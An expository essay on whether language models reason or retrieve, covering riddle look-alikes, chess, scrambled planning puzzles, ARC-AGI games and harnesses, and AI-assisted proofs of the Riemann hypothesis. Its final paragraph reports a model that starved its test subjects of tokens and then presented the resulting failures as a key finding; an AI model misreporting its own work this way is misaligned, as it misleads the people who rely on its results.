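Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) did not use the second control in *Beyond Memorization*. They asked GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 to design finite automata, simple machines that read a string one letter at a time and then accept or reject it. The models solved 84% to 90% of problems from textbooks and websites but only 21% to 59% of new ones. One of the published problems asks for a machine that accepts strings of a's and b's whose third-to-last letter is a. All three models solved it but failed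 a new version in which the fourth-to-last letter must be a and no a may come after "bb". Shelat and colleagues think the two problems require similar reasoning, but the smallest correct machine has 8 states for the published problem and 17 for the new one. The lower score may therefore reflect the extra work as much as the novelty.

### Riddles without a trick

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) come much closer to meeting both conditions in *The Riddle Riddle*. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to make a look-alike without the trick. The answer to one riddle, what to call a fly without wings, is "a walk". In the look-alike, the fly has wings and the answer is "a fly". In another riddle, the safest of three doors is the one with a lion that hasn't eaten for three years, because the lion must be dead. In its look-alike, one of the other doors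 leads to an empty room.

Nine models each attempted all 60 items ten times, with instructions to give one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the replies, and a person who graded 240 of them largely agreed with it. Unexpected answers were accepted if they made logical sense, such as a cowboy arriving just after midnight. A hundred adults at Princeton University each attempted six of the same items on paper.

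| | Genuine riddles correct | Look-alikes correct | Riddles reproduced almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
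| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |

On average, the models solved 84.9% of the genuine riddles and 50.7% of the look-alikes. People found the look-alikes much easier than the genuine riddles, so the look-alikes were not harder in themselves. The models' mistakes were also the kind that retrieval would produce. In 90.8% of their wrong answers to look-alikes, they treated a straightforward question as a trick question.

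The last column comes from a memorization check in which Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle's words and asked it to continue word for word. All nine models almost perfectly completed the riddle whose answer is an echo, but there were others that no model could complete. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the look-alike. Each additional standard deviation of recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 for the riddle and by 0.76 for its look-alike. For a model that would otherwise answer each correctly half the time, that means 59% for the riddle and 43% for the look-alike. It is hard to explain why knowing a riddle would make a simpler question harder unless the stored answer interferes.

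Gemini 3.1 Pro, the exception, recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved 86% of the look-alikes, compared with 35% for Claude. Evidently, a model can have a riddle stored and still solve a changed version of it.

When people saw questions ending in "How is this possible?" with genuine riddles mixed in, they still mostly gave the literal answer. One could argue that a model is right to expect a trick, because the wording invites the listener to look for one and nearly every such question in its training data had one. That explains why the habit arises, but Fascendini and colleagues answer that the model would still be responding to the form of the question without checking its content.

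The comparison with people is uneven in other ways. People had no time limit, whereas the models ran with their thinking modes off and couldn't write out a long train of thought before answering. The researchers also excluded the eight trials in which a participant already knew the riddle, although the models had very probably seen most of the riddles. A fairer comparison might be with people who know them by heart. The results are good evidence of how models answer quickly when they have the original stored, but they don't show what the same models would do with time to think.

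People no longer lead on SimpleBench, a related test of more than 200 multiple-choice questions, many of them trick questions. Nine people averaged 83.7% on it. The team has now crossed out the statement on its website that people outperformed every model tested, including a version of Claude Fable that scored 81.9%.

### Changes that should make no difference

The opposite kind of test changes something that shouldn't affect how to solve the problem. Suppose Alice has four brothers and two sisters, and the question is how many sisters each brother has. The answer is three, because Alice is also his sister. With other small numbers, the method is still to add one to the number of Alice's sisters and ignore the number of brothers.

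In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) gave models four versions of this problem that differed only in the numbers. GPT-4 attempted each version 60 times under each of several prompts. It was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another. Since the versions have the same structure and use only numbers up to seven, none should be harder than the others.

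If GPT-4 had been equally likely to get any version right or wrong, it would have scored about 30 out of 60 on each, and scores near 0 and 60 would almost never occur. So its errors depended on the numbers, which wouldn't happen if it were using a method that works for any numbers.

Nezhurina and colleagues also checked whether the models could carry out the separate steps. They kept the opening sentence about Alice's family but asked how many siblings she has, how many brothers her sister has, or how many girls there are in total. The models solved all versions of these control problems. The question about girls is especially informative because it has the same numerical answer as the original question. The models could count Alice among the girls, but often left her out when asked how many sisters her brother has.

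This shows that the models lacked a reliable general method, but it doesn't show that they retrieved a stored answer. A collection of rules of thumb, like the one that does arithmetic in Llama 3 8B, could also work for some numbers and fail for others. The reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did much better on average, but their scores still varied widely across sets of numbers.

The problem also became less useful as a test once it was public. Nezhurina and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on versions from before and after its release and found signs that the older ones had leaked into its training data. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on problems of this type, it went from solving none to solving most. A published test of this kind can therefore become familiar, and a later model's high score on it may come from retrieval.

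### Stating a rule and applying it

Models can also state a rule correctly and still fail to follow it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) describe how GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then, when asked, said the lines didn't rhyme. They call such failures potemkins, after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

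A teacher can't ask a student to judge every poem ever written, so the teacher asks a few questions that, as far as anyone knows, only somebody who understands haiku would get right. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of such questions a keystone. They argue that it works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku's middle line has eight syllables will get both the definition and the poems wrong. If a model can go wrong in ways that no person does, a correct definition no longer guarantees that its poems will be correct.

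They tested this with 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology on Llama 3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For the concepts a model had defined correctly, the researchers then asked it to decide whether something was an example, to produce an example of its own, and to edit one so that it did or didn't fit. The potemkin rate is

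potemkin rate = wrong answers ÷ all answers, for concepts the model defined correctly

A model can get half of all yes-or-no questions right by guessing, so the error rate on those questions is doubled to give guessing a rate of 1. The average rate for recognizing examples, which was tested with yes-or-no questions, was 0.55, meaning that the models got about 27% of them wrong. The average rate was 0.40 for both producing and editing examples. Those two rates aren't doubled, so 40% of those answers were wrong.

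In another test, a model wrote an example or a counterexample of a concept, and the researchers asked the same model in a separate conversation whether the text was an example. The score was again twice the share of mismatches. GPT-4o scored 0.64, which means that about a third of its answers conflicted with what it had written, while o3-mini scored 0.03. A consistent but mistaken idea of each concept therefore can't fully explain GPT-4o's mismatches.

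The main study lacks a human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. But students do recite definitions they can't apply. The psychology examples came from Reddit posts about whether somebody was overreacting, and experts labelled them. People who can define the sunk cost fallacy might well disagree with those labels too. The models' gap between defining and applying a concept is real, and it resembles the gap in the small models that could recite facts about Zorvathine without drawing conclusions from them. Nobody knows how much larger it is than the same gap in people.

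Chess allows a stricter version of this test, because its rules don't change from one position to another. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested how models choose moves in three sets of 500 positions. The first set came from openings that appear at least a thousand times in a database of games between strong players. For the second, a program played ten random legal moves for each side. For the third, it placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random. These positions are often impossible in a real game, and the chance that any of them was in the training data is negligible.

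The models received the position as a line of text and had to give their move before a short justification, so the justification couldn't help them choose. The table gives the share of moves that were legal. (Each model gave its move in two notations. The GPT rows use one and the other rows use the other, a choice that shifts the GPT models' overall rates by a few points.)

| Model | Known openings | After random moves | Pieces placed at random |
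|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37% | 18% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 72% | 32% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 97% | 79% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 99.8% | 92% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking off | 98% | 83% | 28% |

Pleiss and colleagues also used the chess program Stockfish to measure how much each move worsened the player's position, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn's value). In known openings, the legal moves of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost an average of 26 centipawns, about a quarter of what a random legal move would lose. In the scattered positions, the legal moves of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning were no better than random ones.

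Finding a good move in a strange position is probably harder for anyone, so Pleiss and colleagues put more weight on the illegal moves. They argue that checking legality is no harder in a scattered position than in a familiar one, but their own figures cast doubt on this. A player whose king is under attack, or in check, must deal with the attack, which makes most moves illegal. The player to move is in check in 54% of the scattered positions but in only 0.4% of the known openings, and the positions in check account for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves in the scattered set, depending on the model. The scattered positions therefore do require an extra step.

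Leaving out the positions with a check shrinks the effect but doesn't eliminate it. GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves still rises from 33% after random moves to 52% in scattered positions. Pleiss and colleagues didn't test people on these positions, but they cite an experiment in which novices and experts had to spot a double check on a board with letters instead of the usual symbols. Both groups became slower, but their error rates stayed below 1%.

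The study counted 72% of Claude's answers in the 500 scattered positions as illegal moves. This figure includes 200 unfinished answers in which Claude ignored the required format, began to reason in ordinary text and reached the length limit. Without them, 54% of its moves were illegal.

### When the model can work it out

In a second round of the chess test, GPT-5 could reason at greater length. The share of its moves that were legal rose from 35% to 88% in scattered positions, and all its moves were legal in the other two sets. Pleiss and colleagues nevertheless conclude that written reasoning mostly amplifies memorization, because it helped less per token where precedents were sparse. In known openings, GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens per position and reduced its average loss by 77%, or 22.5% per thousand tokens. In scattered positions, it used about 17,000 tokens and reduced the loss by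 65%, or 3.8% per thousand.

The comparison reverses when the gains are measured in centipawns instead of percentages. Reasoning cut the average loss, with illegal moves counted as 1,000, from about 51 to 12 in known openings and from about 846 to 299 in scattered positions. Per thousand tokens, it saved about 12 centipawns in the openings and about 32 in the scattered positions. Pleiss and colleagues reasonably prefer percentages because the starting losses are so different, but a conclusion about the effect of reasoning shouldn't depend on that choice. A person would also need longer for a position without precedents. The firmer result is that GPT-5 still lost about three pawns' worth per move in the scattered positions, and 12% of its moves there were illegal.

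Scrambled block-stacking puzzles show more clearly what happens during the extra text. Kambhampati's group had found that o1-preview, unlike GPT-4, could still solve many of them. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal representations of QwQ-32B, an open model trained to reason at length, as it works on such puzzles. In one version, "pick up" becomes "attack", and a block on top of another "craves" it. The model has to use the rules in the prompt instead of what it has learned about these words.

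QwQ-32B solved 96% of 300 four-block puzzles with ordinary names and 35% with this set of scrambled names. It wrote about 16,000 tokens for the scrambled version, compared with 3,600 for the ordinary one. GPT-4.1, which also wrote out its steps but much more briefly, fell from 92% to 18%, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 40% to 2%.

Kharlapenko and colleagues tried fifteen sets of names. QwQ's accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%, and it did worst when the new words suggested a different coherent subject, such as planting and harvesting. When given the set of random strings, QwQ identified the puzzle as Blocks World and needed only about 2,000 tokens. Meaningless names may therefore hide a familiar problem less well than misleading ones, including in the random-string tasks on which Gemini 3.1 Pro did so well.

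Every 200 tokens, the researchers averaged the model's internal activity at the places where "attack", which stood for picking up a block, appeared. They did the same for the words that stood for this action in the other sets of names. Over about the first 7,000 tokens, these representations grew more alike, although the words were unrelated. By then, the representation of "attack" was more similar to those of the other words for picking up a block than to those of words for other actions.

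A resemblance doesn't prove that the model uses these representations, so Kharlapenko and colleagues intervened. They took the representation of each action from later in successful solutions, averaged it over all the sets of names and mixed it into the model's activity early in new puzzles:

new activity = ⅔ × old activity + ⅓ × averaged representation

The researchers then rescaled the result to its original size. Accuracy rose by up to about 10 percentage points for some sets of names and by less on average. In the early layers, even random numbers helped, perhaps because they weakened the ordinary meaning of the word. From layer 20 on, the averaged representation helped more than random numbers. In a further test, subtracting the model's own adapted representations lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting mismatched ones.

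These effects are small, and they come from one model and one type of puzzle. But they fit the idea that the model works out from the rules what "attack" does here and uses the result, rather than looking up the word's usual meaning. QwQ's base model developed similar representations when it read QwQ's written solutions. The capacity to adapt apparently existed before the reasoning training, and the training taught the model to write enough text to use it. The stored meanings still interfere, since QwQ failed most of the scrambled puzzles and its success depended on which words replaced the originals.

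Newer models do far better on block stacking with ordinary names. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of these tasks than the competition-winning planner Scorpion Maidu. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) argues that block stacking has the same structure as the path-star task, the planning-like problem that next-token predictors can fail to learn. If so, frontier models now handle a kind of problem that once seemed beyond their basic training.

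### Right once or right every time

A model that gets a changed problem wrong may have retrieved the wrong answer, or it may make occasional mistakes on problems of every kind. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how often models make such occasional mistakes. Their Google benchmark has 544 prompts that most people should find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, or listing the colours of certain letters in a neon sign. The prompts are grouped into 136 families, each with a seed prompt and three close variants.

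The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. With four tries, they reached 100% on the families. But they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies GPT-6.2 Astra as the best model on this measure, with 92.4%. The lowest score in a selection of 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic was 18.6%.

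These figures don't estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the exam is a collection of known weak spots. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts. The five were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite.

The perfect score with four tries shows that the best models were able to do these tasks, so their failures look more like unreliability than a missing ability. The errors seem to be concentrated in certain families, with almost none in the rest. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get sixteen answers out of sixteen right only 61% of the time. If passing a family means getting all four prompts right on all four tries, an average of 85.8% is much too high for the errors to be independent.

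We would expect retrieval to produce concentrated errors, but they have other causes too. About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. A model that can't see clearly whether a mug is steaming will tend to fail on that picture repeatedly without having retrieved anything. To diagnose retrieval, we have to check whether the wrong answers would be right for a similar, familiar problem. The horse named Friday is such an answer, unlike a miscounted mug.

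The same check works for pictures. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Fascendini and colleagues took the idea for their riddles from the psychologist Tomer Ullman, who showed models similar drawings in which the lines had different lengths. The models still called the difference an illusion. If they were only misjudging the lengths, they would make errors in both directions, but their answers match the famous picture.

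## Problems that have no stored answer

A changed riddle still has a famous original, and once researchers publish the changed version, later models may have been trained on that too. When nobody has solved a problem, or its makers have kept it secret, a system has much less relevant stored material to retrieve. In 2026, AI systems solved many problems of both kinds, including video games whose rules the player has to discover and open questions in mathematics.

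### Skill that developers can buy

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, argued in the 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying so much training data that hardly any situation is new to the system. One of Chollet's examples is OpenAI Five, a program that learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It beat the world champions, but some members of the public found ways to beat it reliably within days of being allowed to play against it.

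Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving aside the terms that weight different tasks and skill levels, the measure is an average over many tasks of

generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Generalization difficulty is high when the test situations differ greatly from those the system practised on. If one person learns a card game in twenty rounds and another needs ten million to play equally well, they have the same skill, but the quick learner is far more intelligent by this measure. Block's machine would score zero because its tape already holds a reply to everything the judge could type, so it never has to generalize.

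Chollet also wanted the tasks to be new to the developers, who could otherwise solve them in advance and put the solutions into the program. The test he built on these ideas, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and one rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for example by filling in closed outlines. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle but require only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as counting, simple geometry and the idea of an object.

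### A store of programs

Chollet thinks of a language model more as a store of programs than as a store of answers. In a 2023 essay on prompting, he gives the example of asking a model to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare. Training has given the model something like a program for rewriting text in a given style. The request selects that program and supplies the poem and Shakespeare's name as inputs. The model can also blend related programs, because it holds them as positions in a continuous space rather than as separate entries.

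This resembles Kambhampati's later view that models retrieve methods as well as answers. It also fits induction heads, which apply one copying procedure even to words the model has not encountered before. For Chollet, the difficulty begins when no stored program fits and the system must build a new one. For years the puzzles seemed to confirm that language models couldn't do this. GPT-4o solved about 5% of them. But in December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computing. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to unfamiliar tasks. He suggested that it searched through possible chains of thought for one that solved the puzzle, and that this was in effect writing a program in words.

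A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. That year's best competition entry scored 24%, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In the results released on December 4, 2026, the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). A much smaller model, with 76 million parameters and trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 34 megabytes, so a moderate score doesn't require a large library of human writing.

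Familiarity with the test may still help. In December 2025, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had translated the numbers in the grids into the correct ARC colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. Its training data evidently included a good deal of ARC material. The colour code doesn't reveal the rule of a new puzzle, but having learned hundreds of earlier rules makes a new one easier to guess.

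### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games that each have several levels. The screen is a grid of up to 64 by 64 cells, each holding one of 16 values. The system chooses an action, receives the new screen and chooses again. Nobody tells it what the actions do or what the goal is, so it has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize keeps some of the games hidden so that nobody can memorize them.

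The score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with people playing for the first time. Under the rule published with the games, the score for a completed level is

(human actions ÷ system's actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. If people need 20 actions and a system needs 40, it scores 25%. A system that never finishes the level scores nothing. An overall score of 7.78% could therefore mean that a system finished everything but used about 3.6 times as many actions as people, or that it finished very little.

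In March, the leading score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on July 9 and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 two weeks later. In early September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's interface, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

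The December results show similar gaps for newer models.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Faisal gives the standard scores for the three newer models. ARC Prize lists Claude's 97.7% score without naming the harness, but it presumably comes from an adapter, since the standard score is much lower.

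Success on the static puzzles doesn't guarantee success in the games. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A player has to uncover the evidence in a game by trying things and remembering the results, whereas a puzzle shows it all at once.

### What the adapter keeps

A model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it acts. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the adapter preserves the reasoning itself from one request to the next. When the conversation grows too long, the adapter replaces older material with a shorter version, a process called compaction.

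A person playing under the standard conditions would forget their reasoning after every move and have to continue the game from a notebook. The people who set the human baseline could remember theirs, so preserving the model's reasoning with the adapter makes the comparison fairer. The standard harness is better for comparing companies because it treats every model the same. Outsiders can't read the reasoning the adapter preserves, which is a drawback for anyone studying how the model plays.

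OpenAI had noticed the problem in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes GPT-5.6's low score as puzzling because the model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. Retaining the model's reasoning and turning on compaction tripled the score. With these settings, GPT-5.6 completed all six levels of a public game in which no frontier model had got past the first under official conditions. The 7.78% therefore partly reflected what the harness discarded, as well as how well GPT-5.6 could reason.

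But memory doesn't explain all of the difference between the models. If the tripling started from 7.78%, GPT-5.6 reached about 23% with its reasoning preserved, well below the 62.7% that GPT-6 Astra reached without that help. Thinking longer about each move added almost nothing once Astra could keep what it had worked out. Its score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum with the standard harness, but stayed between 98.4% and 99.9% over the same range with the adapter.

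ARC Prize also reports that Astra represented the games as sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves. Each game had its own rules, so the ones Astra wrote down for a game it had just started weren't already in its weights. The transformer trained on planetary orbits, by contrast, predicted positions almost perfectly without arriving at Newton's law.

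### Rules written as a program

A harness called Schema requires a model to play this way. The model must write the rules of each game as a computer program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan.

In a made-up game, pressing "right" makes a blue square slide until it meets a grey cell. The model writes a program with that rule, and the program reproduces every screen so far. Then the square slides over a yellow cell and all the grey cells disappear. The program had predicted that they would stay, so the model adds a rule about yellow cells and replays the whole record to check that the old predictions still hold. When the program matches everything observed, the system can try thousands of move sequences inside it and send only the best one to the real game. The trial moves don't affect the score, which counts only real actions.

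A program could also match the record with a lookup table that lists every past screen and what followed it, but the table would have no prediction for a new screen. To play well, the program has to contain rules that apply to positions the agent hasn't reached yet.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a related system that runs on an open model without internet access. The agent tests its guesses about a game with short batches of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files, which remain available after older text drops out of the context. The agent is not trained on the test games, so anything it learns about a particular game is in its context or its files. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3.

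These systems also use retrieval. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won the contest's best paper prize for a method that gives a model the complete history of its play and lets it search that history with code. According to the blog of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, a method that keeps the history in a log and retrieves only the relevant parts matched Schema's scores using about a fifth of the tokens. In these methods, the agent retrieves facts that it gathered itself about the present game.

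### Is the reasoner the model or the system?

Since the same weights produced both 62.7% and 99.9%, one might say that the reasoner is the whole system and the model is only a part of it. A person doing long division on paper is in a similar position. Most people couldn't divide large numbers without the paper, but nobody credits the paper with knowing how to divide.

But the paper doesn't contain the method, and a harness may. If the harness's designers had worked out the games and written the rules into the software, they would have done the reasoning. The hidden games prevent that, because the designers finish the harness before they know the rules. Schema's designers contribute a general strategy, which is to write the rules as a program, test it and plan with it. But any particular rule about yellow cells has to come from what the model writes and how the game responds.

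The working definition of reasoning requires steps that depend on the present case, and the steps in these systems clearly do. Some steps happen inside the model, and others happen when the harness runs a program the model wrote. It seems most accurate to credit the whole system with the result, and researchers can measure what each part contributes by swapping parts. Changing the model from Gemini 4 Argon to Claude Fable 5.2 under the standard harness raises the score by 31 points. Changing the harness raises Gemini's score by 48 points. With Astra, the model itself came up with explicit rules and a notation for them, so part of the strategy that Schema's designers had to supply is now in the model.

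A perfect score still doesn't show whether these systems are intelligent by Chollet's measure, because the games count actions during play but not the experience that went into training. A developer might train a model on thousands of home-made games with similar mechanics, giving it much of the skill before the test, just as the Dota program gained its skill from years of play. Using new games limits this advantage but doesn't eliminate it. A perfect score does show that the system can learn rules nobody has given it, in no more actions than people need.

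### Proofs that nobody had written

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) explains it for lay readers in terms of how closely the number of primes up to n matches the number expected if each whole number x were prime with probability 1/ln x. For n = 1,000,000, the expected number is about 78,627, and the actual number is 78,498. According to the hypothesis, the error never grows much faster than the square root of n, which is 1,000 in this case.

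The proof was written in 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones. The next day, the organizations behind Lean and its mathematics library, mathlib, confirmed that the proof was correct. As with Levesque's sums, a near match isn't enough, because a stored proof of a similar theorem fails in Lean unless somebody adapts every step that depends on the difference.

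No complete proof of the Riemann Hypothesis existed for Claude to retrieve. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had spent years on a 940-page manuscript, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Masullo's approach is different and, by Masullo's own account, far from ready.

OpenAI's results from October cover many more problems, with less human help. On October 6, the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, describes each as solving a well-known open problem, but often several manuscripts address the same one. Retraction Watch reported that the model had solved or made progress on 372 problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given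 the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

The model therefore made progress on about 9% of the problems, and a defender of the retrieval view could suggest that known methods happened to be enough for those. This is hard to rule out when successes are chosen after the event. The solution of the Riemann hypothesis partly counters the suggestion, because it can't be explained by saying that the model chose an easy problem. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that people had named the hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a sign of dangerously advanced AI.

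These results rule out the retrieval of finished answers, but a system could still be retrieving and recombining known methods. In a sense no proof could rule that out, because mathematicians also build new proofs from known theorems and techniques. Recombination alone, however, doesn't explain how the system chooses which methods to combine. If a proof took twenty steps and each step used one of a thousand known results, there would be 10⁶⁰ possible sequences, nearly all of them useless. The system has to choose among them according to the problem at hand, and by the working definition that choice is reasoning, even if every result it uses is already known.

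The evidence is mixed on the narrower claim that the machine never adds a new ingredient. In the first days after the Riemann proof's release, nobody had reported new concepts or techniques in it. But OpenAI also released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on October 6. According to Aaronson's earlier post *The Mathocalypse*, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on that conjecture for years, saw a completely new construction in the proof.

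### What the proof says about the machine

Aaronson's title is ironic. "Stochastic parrots" is a phrase from 2021 for systems that string words together without reference to meaning, and Aaronson evidently thinks it no longer suits a machine that can do this. The joke is a fair reply to anyone who expected such systems to repeat what people had already written, but Aaronson doesn't offer an argument about mechanism.

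The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) is more sceptical about Claude's share in the result. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, he calls the result truly amazing but denies that AI achieved it alone. Alpöge guided the work for months, and Marcus believes current AI could not have done it without such a person. The pair also relied on Lean and on mathlib, which contains over two million lines of mathematics that people formalized over many years. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's brute-force victory over Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, which didn't carry over to much else.

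Alpöge's guidance limits what this one proof shows about Claude working alone. How much depends on what he supplied, and he has written that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Guidance can't explain the October results in the same way, since OpenAI's model mostly worked from one prompt per problem. Guidance also doesn't turn the remaining work into retrieval. Even if Alpöge chose the approach, Claude still had to find steps that nobody had written down, as a doctoral student does when a supervisor has suggested the approach.

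The comparison with Deep Blue fits less well, because IBM's Deep Blue could only play chess, while models like Claude also write software and play unfamiliar games. Marcus's point about checking still stands. In mathematics, a system can find out for certain whether an attempt has worked, but in medicine and business it mostly can't. Yudkowsky expects the methods to carry over to anything that can be definitively tested. He and Marcus therefore largely agree about where the methods should work, but differ over how much of the world can be tested this way.

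### What the proof is worth to people

These commentators disagree less about the proof's value. Aaronson expects that mathematicians won't be satisfied until they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, which may take years. Marcus finds the proof inelegant, sees no general lessons in it so far, and cites its length as 250,000 pages. That figure was a joke, and Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later put the true length at 60,000 pages and guessed that most of it was unnecessary.

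Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, who work on the philosophy of mathematics, go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof should be intelligible, that mathematicians should be able to share it, and that it should give people insight. For most of history, people had to grasp the key ideas to prove a theorem. A proof also gives its reader a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it. A formal proof can establish its conclusion even when nobody understands it, because a machine can check it.

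The argument is strong for a proof this long. Checking 60,000 pages at ten pages a day would take more than sixteen years, so in practice people believe the theorem because Lean accepted the proof. But De Toffoli and Duede concede that mathematicians already trust one another for results outside their own fields. A much shorter version of the proof also appeared on November 25. It has 76,000 lines of Lean, less than half a percent of the original, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with computer checks. A group of people could study a proof of that length, though it still isn't an explanation.

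None of this shows whether Claude reasoned. If a mathematician wrote a correct proof in a private notation that nobody else could read, it would fail De Toffoli and Duede's test, but nobody would conclude that the mathematician had copied it. A student could also recite a clear proof from memory. A proof's intelligibility affects what readers gain from it, but doesn't show how somebody found it. The Lean certificate doesn't show whether Claude understands the proof in the working sense either. To find out, one would have to ask Claude to explain the central ideas, say which assumptions matter and adapt the argument to a related problem.

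### Research without a checker

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested models on work that no program can check. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models tasks that the group's staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the output against the standards for human employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. The output for every task would have been sent back for revision if a person had submitted it.

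The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgment. They could suggest promising directions for research but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Astra had revised its rules in an ARC game whenever the screen showed that a prediction had failed. In the pilot experiment, it would have had to check its own set-up for mistakes without that kind of feedback.

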